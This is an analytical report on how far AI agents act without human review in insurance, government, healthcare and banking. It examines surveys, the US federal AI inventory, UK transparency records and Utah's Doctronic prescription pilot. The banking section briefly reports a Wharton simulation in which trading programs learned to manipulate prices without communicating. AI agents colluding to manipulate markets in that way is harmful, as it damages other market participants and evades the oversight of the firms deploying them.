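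The measured adoption rate depends on what counts as adoption and who answers the survey. Suppose 100 of 500 insurers respond and 60 of them say they use AI agents, a rate of 60%. If 25 of those 60 have only a chatbot that answers questions, and another 20 are still running a trial, then 15% of respondents use agents in production. If only a fifth of the 400 insurers that didn't respond use agents, the 60% falls to 28% for the whole sector. Adoption can also be measured by share of work. If autonomous agents complete 20,000 of the 20 million tasks the 100 respondents handle each month, they do 0.1% of the work.

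A reminder sent to the wrong customer does little harm, so it could be worth letting even an unreliable agent send reminders without review. If one insurer let an agent refuse 500 claims a month without review, that would be stronger evidence of reliability than all the reminders, but it would hardly change the 2% figure.

### Measuring Agents in Production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) questioned engineers who build agents, rather than executives who buy them, for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, then based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Only 111 respondents gave their system's stage, so most of the drop from 306 to 86 comes from skipped questions rather than from agents that had not reached pilot use.

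Every question about the systems was optional, so the best-known findings rest on even fewer answers. The respondents weren't a random sample, but the last column shows how far each figure could be off by chance if they had been.

| Finding | Share | Answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs a person | 68% | 60 survey responses | 56–79% |
| People evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses | 57–86% |
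| The team does without a formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams | 53–89% |
| "Core technical performance", which includes reliability, ranks first | 38% | 29 survey responses | 23–56% |

The first finding is the most relevant to autonomy. 47% of the systems stop even sooner, after at most four steps. But the survey asked how many steps the agent can run before it requires "user input", which could just be the user's next request. An agent could pay a supplier in three steps, wait for new instructions, and count among the 68% although nobody reviewed the payment.

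Pan and colleagues report that 74% of the agents use human evaluation and 52% use a language model as a judge. Their summary describes the 74% as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could select every method that gave them confidence in the output, so the figure includes any agent that uses human evaluation at all. The human methods listed included expert review and deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave, neither of which necessarily involves approving each output before it takes effect.

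The interviews are better evidence that people remain in charge. Typically, the agent suggests an action and an expert approves it. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents can diagnose a fault in a computer system and propose a repair, but an engineer has to carry it out. In a system for obtaining insurers' approval of treatment, a language model gives each of the agent's outputs a confidence score, and experts check the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. The team often learns of a mistake only later, when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

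Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, partly because regulated fields have little public data and building a test could take months of expert labelling. Instead, they compared versions of the agent on live users, collected feedback and monitored the results. This supports the idea that firms learn things from deployment that public benchmarks can't show. However, only 39% of the survey respondents who answered the question had compared their agent with the people or software that did the job before. The rest may know that users like the agent without knowing whether it makes fewer mistakes than what it replaced.

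Pan and colleagues call reliability the top development challenge. The survey evidence for this is thin, because the group of issues that 11 of 29 engineers ranked first also includes speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. The interviews support the conclusion more directly, since many teams described limiting what their agents could do because they couldn't trust them with more. Agents still in research also tended to run for more steps than deployed ones, which suggests that organisations deliberately limit autonomy when real users are involved.

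The sample probably leans towards successful, technically advanced teams. Pan and colleagues recruited through a Berkeley summit and online course, industry meetups, social media and their own contacts, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Respondents decided for themselves what to call an agent, and the survey also accepted "assistants". Recruitment clearly affected some answers, since 61% of the surveyed systems used ready-made frameworks for building agents, compared with three of the 20 systems in the interviews. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

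The study is also a year old. The teams interviewed used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. Engineers may now let agents run much longer, so the 68% figure is most useful as a baseline for a repeat of the survey.

### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. This is relevant to regulated industries partly because it covers the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and decides benefit claims much as an insurer does. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out the inventory's fields, which include each system's purpose, supplier, stage of development and start date. For a deployed "high-impact" system, the agency must also say whether it tested the system beforehand, commissioned an independent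 review and monitors for harm, and whether there is a fail-safe and a way to appeal. There is no field for the error rate, the share of outputs that people review, or who pays for mistakes.

The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. Agencies can also group common office uses, such as drafting documents or writing code, instead of reporting each one separately.

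Even the growth in the total is hard to interpret. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 the year before, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. NASA went from 18 entries to 425. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's use of AI hadn't changed much, but that it now reported research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the 70% increase would be about 50%.

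Many entries describe systems that agencies have not yet deployed. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 1,040 deployed systems, 29% of the total, and 1,479 that agencies are still developing or buying. Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that VA's entries rose from 227 to 367, or 62%, but the number in active use rose only from 130 to 138, or 6%. Treating the rise in entries as a rise in adoption would therefore overstate growth about tenfold. VA has not yet deployed one of the new entries, a clinical AI agent for the department's patient records.

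Many of the answers about safeguards are missing. AI Analytics finds no answer on pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact systems, but this overstates the problem because agencies don't have to answer until they deploy a system. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact systems and still found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. An agency may have tested a system and left the answer blank, so outsiders can't tell from a blank whether the system was tested.

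Agencies apply the high-impact label very differently, so it is an unreliable way to find uses with serious consequences. VA gives it to 215 of its 367 entries and the Department of Health and Human Services to two of 447. A system qualifies only if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can argue that a system that only informs an official doesn't qualify. According to FedScoop, some agencies removed the label from systems around the April 2026 deadline for making high-impact uses comply with the safety rules. They may have had good reasons, but a fall in the number of high-impact systems doesn't necessarily mean that agencies are using AI more cautiously.

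Agencies had to publish their 2025 lists by late January 2026, and the combined version followed by mid-April. This delay matters less than the lack of stable identifiers for many entries, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow a system from year to year and see when an agency stopped reviewing the system's work. Brookings had to match about 1,000 entries by agency and name. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had already found errors in an earlier review of 23 agencies and recommended that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories.

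### One entry in detail

VA's entry for TERA Memorandum Automation is unusually informative. The tool helps staff write memos on veterans' exposure to toxic substances by filling in answers from a veteran's records, and a claims processor completes the memo. According to Military Times, VA says the tool is 98.12% accurate and has assisted with more than 181,000 forms, saving about 54,600 hours. That is about 18 minutes per form.

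| What a forecaster wants to know | What the inventory offers |
|---|---|
| How serious is a mistake? | VA classes the system as high-impact |
| Does a person review the output? | A claims processor completes each memo, but no field asks how often processors correct the system |
| Did it pass an acceptance test? | A multiple-choice answer on testing, with no pass mark |
| How often is it wrong? | An accuracy figure, which VA chose to include |
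| What error rate would make VA stop? | No field |
| Who pays for mistakes? | No field |
| Did VA renew it after seeing it work? | The stage of development, but no reason if VA retires the system |

VA's 98.12% accuracy figure could mean the share of forms or the share of answers that were correct. If 98.12% of forms were entirely correct, the system made a mistake on about 3,400 of them. If 98.12% of answers were correct, and each form had ten, about 17% of forms, or more than 31,000, would contain at least one mistake. Processors may have caught nearly all of these or very few.

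The system only assists, so VA's decision to use it would be fairly weak evidence of reliability anyway. VA also bears little of the loss from an error. If a wrong memo leads VA to refuse a benefit, the veteran goes without the money unless an appeal succeeds.

Even complete answers would not show whether safeguards work in practice. VA classified clinical uses of AI chat tools as high-impact, a status that requires testing and human oversight. Yet the VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found limited coordination on patient safety, which an outsider could not have learned from the inventory.

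A contract could supply most of the information missing from the table. It might require the supplier to get 99% of 2,000 past forms right before VA pays, reduce the fee in any month when errors exceed 2%, cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees, and run for a year with options to renew. The error limit would be especially informative, because a supplier that knows its product well would be reluctant to promise a rate it expects to miss. The liability cap would show how much of the loss the buyer bears.

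### Contracts, device lists and insurance filings

Outsiders can seldom read such clauses. USAspending, the US government's public spending database, lists each contract's supplier, value and dates with a short description, but doesn't include the contract itself. Entries usually appear within weeks, or after about three months for the Defense Department. Someone who requests a copy of a contract may wait months and receive it with the commercial terms blacked out. Agents are also hard to find in the data when an agency buys them through a reseller or as part of a larger software licence. This gap is serious because contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal systems for which agencies gave details, according to Brookings.

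Renewals appear in the spending data and are better evidence than first purchases. Renewal of a standalone agent after a year of use would be worth noting, but renewal of one bundled with an office suite that the agency needs anyway would be very weak evidence.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices gives each product's name, maker, medical speciality and date of authorisation. Its summaries often describe the tests a device passed, so the list is a better source on accuracy than the federal inventory. But it doesn't show how many hospitals use a device or how closely doctors check it, so it wouldn't have shown how rarely clinics used the retinal screening system. The FDA updates the list periodically and doesn't claim it is complete. Agents that only handle paperwork generally won't appear on it.

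Insurers' filings with US state regulators contain policy wordings and often the rules for setting prices. They are the earliest of these records because some states must approve the wording before a policy goes on sale, though others accept it at the time of use or shortly afterwards. An insurer that files an AI exclusion wants the option of refusing to cover AI-related losses, but the filing does not show how many customers receive the clause or how often AI has caused a loss. Insurers can ask regulators to keep pricing models confidential, and specialist insurers that cover unusual risks are mostly exempt from filing their wordings. The filings also contain little about the agents insurers use themselves, for instance to handle claims.

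### British transparency records

The UK requires central government bodies to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies the rule from the pilot stage. Departments can withhold details for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Hospital trusts appear to fall outside the requirement, so the register is unlikely to cover decisions like Chelsea and Westminster's.

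These records include a section on the tool's role in the organisation's work. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology department's record for a chatbot that answers questions about government services, shows that the tool takes no decisions or actions for users. A reader can therefore rule it out as an agent, which is often impossible with the US inventory. Evidence on the chatbot's performance is in a separate source, Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots and that the team measured accuracy and reliability.

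The records have been slow to appear. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 15 months after the government announced the requirement. There were 125 by the spring of 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and a GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, showed 155 in November. Much of this growth came from a backlog. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the eligible tools it had identified in its departments by that March. The growth in the number of records therefore mostly reflects how fast civil servants completed the forms.

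Some important tools may be missing. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, reported in June 2026 that the register had no record of two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum cases, one to summarise interviews and the other to search policy documents. After pilots in 2024, the Home Office had fully introduced the search tool in July 2025 and the summariser in April 2026. It describes both as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision. However, the official policy also covers tools that "meaningfully assist" a decision, and a summary that omits part of an applicant's account could affect the result.

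Tools with no record in the register may still have been tested. The Home Office had evaluated both pilots, and when a member of Parliament asked about error rates, the minister explained that officials in test and comparison groups had logged information on each case (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026). The US inventory doesn't require any agency to use a comparison group. For a particular high-stakes tool, parliamentary questions and audits may therefore be more useful than the register.

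### Official, academic and vendor surveys

Official surveys usually have the best samples. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, for example, draws from a register of American employers and repeats its questions every few weeks. But a survey of the whole economy has room for only a few questions on AI, and a yes to "does your business use AI?" could mean anything from a spelling checker to an agent that pays claims. Financial supervisors can ask the firms they oversee more detailed questions. Those firms may answer carefully, but they also have reason to emphasise human oversight, because the supervisor could order them to add more.

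Academic surveys tend to have better questions but worse samples. Pan and colleagues could promise confidentiality, so they learned about step limits and access rights that companies rarely publish, but they had to rely on whoever was willing to talk. Their team includes employees of IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and several technology companies helped fund the research. There is no sign that these ties changed the results, which are hardly flattering to the industry, but they may have influenced which firms took part.

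Vendors can survey many more people. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, surveyed 1,300 professionals in 2024, about four times as many as Pan and colleagues did. Such a company is likely to reach people who already use agents, and it benefits if non-users feel left behind. Consultancies that sell advice on adopting AI have a similar interest. Pan and colleagues add that commercial reports typically explain little about their methods, so readers often can't correct for the bias.

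Vendors have logs of what their customers' agents did, which officials and academics can't easily get. A log could show how many actions a person approved, how many took effect without approval, and how these shares changed after a new model arrived. It would cover only one vendor's customers, and clicking "approve" doesn't prove that anyone read the output. Even so, a monthly count of unreviewed actions by type of task would be more useful to a forecaster than another survey of how many firms use agents.

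Trends can be informative even when a sample is biased. If a vendor's respondents are always twice as likely as other firms to use agents, a doubling in the survey still reflects a doubling in the sector. This works only if the vendor keeps the same questions, definitions and kind of respondent. A change in definition can easily be mistaken for growth, as NASA's 407 extra entries show.

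## What do deployments in healthcare show?

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI agent would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, at first with a doctor checking every renewal and later without one. Doctronic, a start-up that also runs a free health chatbot, developed the agent. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first of its kind approved by any US state. The programme is a staged release, in which an organisation reduces human review step by step as the system meets set conditions. Utah has published the contract, the early results and some of the arguments about them, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most decisions inside hospitals.

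### How the Utah pilot works

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a network that supplies dispensing records. It then asks whether the medicine is working and whether the patient has had side effects, allergies or recent illness, or takes other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

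Utah normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, so the pilot needed a waiver. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreement. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for relying on the agent as the named prescriber of a renewal.

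The second promise makes the pilot less informative, because a doctor whose licence is safe has less reason to insist on a reliable agent. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched".

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin and the memorandum names a kidney test that is relevant to renewing it.

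Accounts differ on how many cases doctors must check before the agent can work alone. Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 decisions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement requires review for the first 250 patients overall. The state has since changed the rule. According to its FAQ, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the AI policy office's approval before it can advance.

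Utah has used a similar design for Nolla Health, whose app diagnoses mild acne and prescribes skin treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages, and the table compares them with Doctronic's original stages.

| Phase | Doctronic, as signed in 2025 | Nolla Health, from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 250 patients, with a doctor reviewing every decision before it takes effect | 100 patients, with a doctor approving every prescription first |
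| Two | 1,000 patients, with a doctor reviewing every decision afterwards | 500 patients, with a doctor reviewing prescriptions daily afterwards |
| Three | A doctor reviews 5–10% of renewals each month | A doctor reviews a sample each week |

The agent already acts autonomously in phase two, because a patient can collect the medicine before a doctor reviews the case. The Doctronic agreement lists several measures of progress, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark for them. According to the FAQ, clinical tools must usually reach a numeric agreement rate before they advance. Unless the state publishes that number for Doctronic, outsiders won't know what error rate it accepted when it let the agent enter phase two.

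### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the agent, so 97% of the recommended renewals were accepted by at least one doctor. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

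At these rates, the agent would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those recommendations and the second would clear about 43 of the 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor accepted. The agent would escalate the other 280 requests to a doctor, about 87 of them needlessly.

The 22 renewals aren't necessarily dangerous, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may well renew the prescription once the result arrives. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its agent and its doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

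The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor, because second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the agent, so their opinions could only raise its score. If they had also reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first doctors approved, and had disagreed with the agent on one in twenty of those, both doctors would have agreed with it on about 86% of all renewals.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. If independent reviewers confirm this, it will be better evidence for the agent than the 97%, because doctors often differ on whether a patient needs another test.

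Before the pilot, Doctronic had advertised a much higher number, claiming that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The exact figure, 99.2%, comes from a study that Doctronic's founders co-wrote. The study covered 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not prescription renewals, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

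Disagreement was 0.8% in that study and 9% in the pilot, or 3% on the generous count. The advertised figure was a poor guide to how often a doctor would question a renewal, much as Epic's own figures were a poor guide to how its first sepsis model performed at Michigan. The difference doesn't mean that the agent got worse, because the two studies measured different things.

Even the lower figures may be too favourable, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who have some reason to approve of their employer's product. A bigger problem is that they judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the agent didn't ask, the doctor would see an ordinary case and approve it. High agreement shows only that the agent and the doctor draw similar conclusions from the same, possibly incomplete, facts.

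According to the state's memorandum, Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed but doesn't reliably include laboratory results, new diagnoses or a hospital's notes. The memorandum adds that human prescribers often lack this information too. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose records they can't see, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. The comparison with human prescribers is fair, but the memorandum also says that a patient's history matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the agent's job.

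### What 250 reviews can show

If the 250 reviews in phase one found no failures, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/250, or 1.2%, so up to 12 in every 1,000 renewals could still be bad.

Doctronic's record wasn't perfect, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the first results had covered 250 requests, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor would have accepted. The 95% confidence interval for their share of the recommended renewals would be roughly 1% to 6%.

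The original rule was weakest for drugs that are both risky and less common. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, doctors would have reviewed only about ten such renewals before the agent could issue them alone. Ten clean reviews are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Under the new rule, doctors would check 250 renewals in that group, and if all were clean, the failure rate could be at most about 1.2%. If the state's groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, phase one has grown from 250 patients to 2,250 prescriptions. It will take longer, but the decision to end it will be based on much more evidence.

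All of this assumes the agent stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how many escalations were overly cautious. Patients would face fewer needless delays, but a looser agent may also approve more doubtful cases, and the reviews from phase one would describe the stricter version. The state welcomed the caution and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it, according to a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

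### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for years.

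The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The state's main argument is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it also limits what the pilot has shown. If the doctors make the renewals safe, the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of how the agent would perform without them.

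Some of the clinical criticism was specific enough to change the pilot, though a forecaster might discount the board's letter because doctors have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the state removed flecainide from the pilot. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones. The state's May memorandum also proposed that the agent screen patients for signs of bleeding before renewing a blood thinner, and send them to a doctor if they report any.

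In the memorandum, the office considered requiring patients to give Doctronic access to their health records, but preferred to have Doctronic recommend it and record why patients decline. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might have shut many of them out. The office also argued that the drugs for which records matter most were already off the list. That argument looks weaker because the office proposed many extra safeguards for the drugs still on the list.

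Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes a medical journal commentary in which Michelle Mello objected that the program had little evidence from before the launch and no plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun a third-party evaluation and set up a working group with the medical board. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, similarly worried that human review would become occasional.

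About seven months in, Doctronic's pilot in Utah was still in phase one. The delay isn't much evidence against the agent, because the state had raised the number of reviews it required. The original term ended in October 2026, and the office can choose to extend it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October.

### Reliability or permissive law?

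In the earlier examples, a hospital or bank weighed an agent's errors against its benefits, but no hospital did this for Doctronic's agent. Doctronic built the agent, operates it, employs the doctors who review it and hopes that other states will follow Utah. It would want to deploy even a mediocre agent if the state allowed it.

Doctronic also has a financial reason to end the reviews. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal, which it says covers identity checks and retrieving records. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour spends two minutes on each case, the review alone costs $5. The company would lose money on every renewal a doctor reviewed, however reliable the agent was.

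Doctronic's share of the losses was unclear at the start. Its terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. With a $200 cap, Doctronic would bear 0.2% of the loss from a $100,000 injury. A court might have ignored the cap, because the agreement preserved patients' legal remedies, but a company that expected the cap to hold would have had little to fear from errors.

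The state has tightened the rules here too. The May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. If an outside insurer agreed to cover the agent, that would be some evidence of reliability, because the insurer would lose money if it had misjudged the risk. Self-insurance by a start-up is much weaker evidence, because the start-up might not have enough money to pay a large claim.

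Federal law is the remaining obstacle, and a state can't waive it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorised it. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decision can escape regulation as a device if the professional can independently check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA relaxed its reading of that exemption in January 2026, but an agent that renews a prescription before any doctor has seen the case still doesn't fit it easily. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

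So far the pilot is mainly evidence of permissive law. Utah's FAQ describes an agreement as a decision that a use is worth studying, not an endorsement. Because doctors check everything in phase one, the state might admit an unreliable agent almost as readily as a reliable one, say with probability 0.8 rather than 0.9. A forecaster who gave Doctronic's agent a 50% chance of being reliable should then raise that to only 53% on learning that it had been admitted.

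A move to phase two would be more informative, especially for blood thinners and after an independent evaluation. If the state had a 50% chance of approving that move for a reliable agent and a 10% chance for an unreliable one, approval would raise a forecaster's estimate that the agent is reliable from 50% to 83%. These numbers are guesses, but the second decision clearly depends more on how well the agent works.

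The programme's growth fits the same reading. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, from Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness, which could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Doctors had reviewed every renewal in the Doctronic results that Utah published in May, so those results couldn't show that unreviewed prescribing is safe. The state did choose milder uses this time. A wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong heart drug, which may justify requiring a doctor's advance approval for only Nolla's first 100 patients. However, Nolla's app makes a diagnosis, which Doctronic's agent doesn't do.

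### Note-taking tools

AI scribes are far more common than prescribing agents. They record the conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs. Most aren't agents in the full sense, because they take no action beyond drafting the note. They are useful evidence here because researchers have tested them in randomised trials.

At UCLA Health, Paul Lukac and his colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent about 10% less time on each note than the control group, while those using Microsoft's scribe showed no clear time saving. Doctors in the trial reported that the scribes' drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes. A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger benefit, with doctors spending around half an hour less on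 documentation each day.

All 43 US health systems in an autumn 2024 survey were already trying or using AI scribes, about a year before the two trials appeared. Adoption therefore came before the best evidence, and it correctly predicted that the tools would be useful to at least some doctors. It didn't predict that the drafts would be accurate enough to file unread, and no health system needed them to be. A doctor who has just seen the patient can quickly notice an invented symptom in the draft, but may find it harder to notice that one has been left out.

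The trials mostly measured time and burnout, which is unsurprising because hospitals buy the product to relieve their doctors. A trial that planted errors in the drafts and counted how many of them the doctors corrected would reveal much more about whether a doctor's signature is a real check.

### How many hospitals test their AI?

A hospital's decision to adopt a tool is better evidence of reliability if the hospital has tested the tool on its own patients. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to examine how common such testing is. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, such as those that estimate which patients will deteriorate. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. So roughly 40% of the surveyed hospitals used predictive models and had tested their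 accuracy locally.

The share has probably risen. In the 2024 round of the survey, about four in five hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated its accuracy. But a hospital can answer yes after a thorough study or after a glance at a vendor's dashboard, and neither round shows that hospitals tested the tool before it went live. The questions were also about predictive models, and agents are harder to test because a hospital has to check what the agent did at each step as well as whether one number was right.

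Nong's team found that wealthier hospitals, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test their models. Most hospitals got their models from the supplier of their records system, so many of those that didn't test were relying on the same few developers. The decisions of a thousand such hospitals may therefore reflect only a handful of independent judgements. A forecaster weighting hospitals' decisions could start by separating wealthy academic centres from the rest, though a model that tests well at a teaching hospital may not perform as well at a small rural one.

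### Where human review has ended

Prior authorization is the main task on which US hospitals have let agents act alone. At MUSC Health, agents complete 40% of these requests with no human involvement. The insurer still examines each request, so the hospital can drop its own review without removing every check. If an agent omits a scan result, the insurer will probably refuse or query the request, which alerts the hospital to the mistake. Staff can then fix it, though the patient may wait longer for treatment.

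The insurer is less likely to catch errors in the patient's favour. If the agent enters a more serious diagnosis than the record supports, the insurer may approve the request. Nobody would notice unless someone later audited the claim, and the hospital might then have to repay the money. A low refusal rate could therefore mean either that the agent is accurate or that it exaggerates diagnoses.

| Task | Human review before the output takes effect | Later chance to catch a mistake |
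|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | The doctor edits and signs | Other clinicians read the record |
| Prior authorization at MUSC Health | None for 40% of requests | The insurer examines the request |
| Benign skin lesions at Chelsea and Westminster | None | The patient returns if the lesion changes |
| Diabetic retinopathy screening | None for the diagnosis | The next yearly test |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | A doctor approves each one in phase one | The pharmacist can query the renewal |

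The clinical tools that work alone in this table are DERM and the retinal screening system, which classify images and aren't agents. Each does one narrow job and was studied in real clinics before doctors stopped reviewing its output. The agents that work alone fill in forms. US law generally doesn't treat administrative software as a medical device, so hospitals can adopt these agents without the kind of trial that the retinal system needed. Their adoption is therefore weaker evidence that they rarely make mistakes.

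## What do deployments in banking show?

Like hospitals, banks use agents for many tasks but give them little authority over the most consequential decisions. The best evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 86% of them used AI. Of the 105 that answered detailed questions about agents, 80% had deployed at least one, and another 14% planned to within a year.

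| What the firm lets at least one agent do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except that some actions need a person's approval | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The 2% figure represents only about two firms. If the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The figure also understates autonomous use. For example, if a bank's rules let an agent unblock a card once the customer confirms a purchase, nobody reviews the agent's work first, but the survey would probably count the bank in the 46%. Between 46% and 70% of the firms let an agent act in at least one of the last three ways, depending on how much the groups overlap. The survey doesn't show how many of those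 actions a person approves first.

Few firms let agents handle money. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the next year, for sensitive work such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Productivity and coding agents were the most common. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

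This caution fits the threshold model, since mistakes with money are expensive. But firms could have other reasons to keep a reliable agent away from payments. Ordinary software already carries out most payments on a customer's instruction, so an agent may have little to add. Regulation is another reason. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out its expectations of firms and technology providers. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. In trading, even agents that work well individually could cause problems together. The Chinese summary mentions a Wharton simulation in which trading programs gradually began to manipulate prices without ever communicating.

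### What changed after 2024

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered 118 firms, 75% of which used AI. Their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making in 55% of cases and were fully autonomous in 2%.

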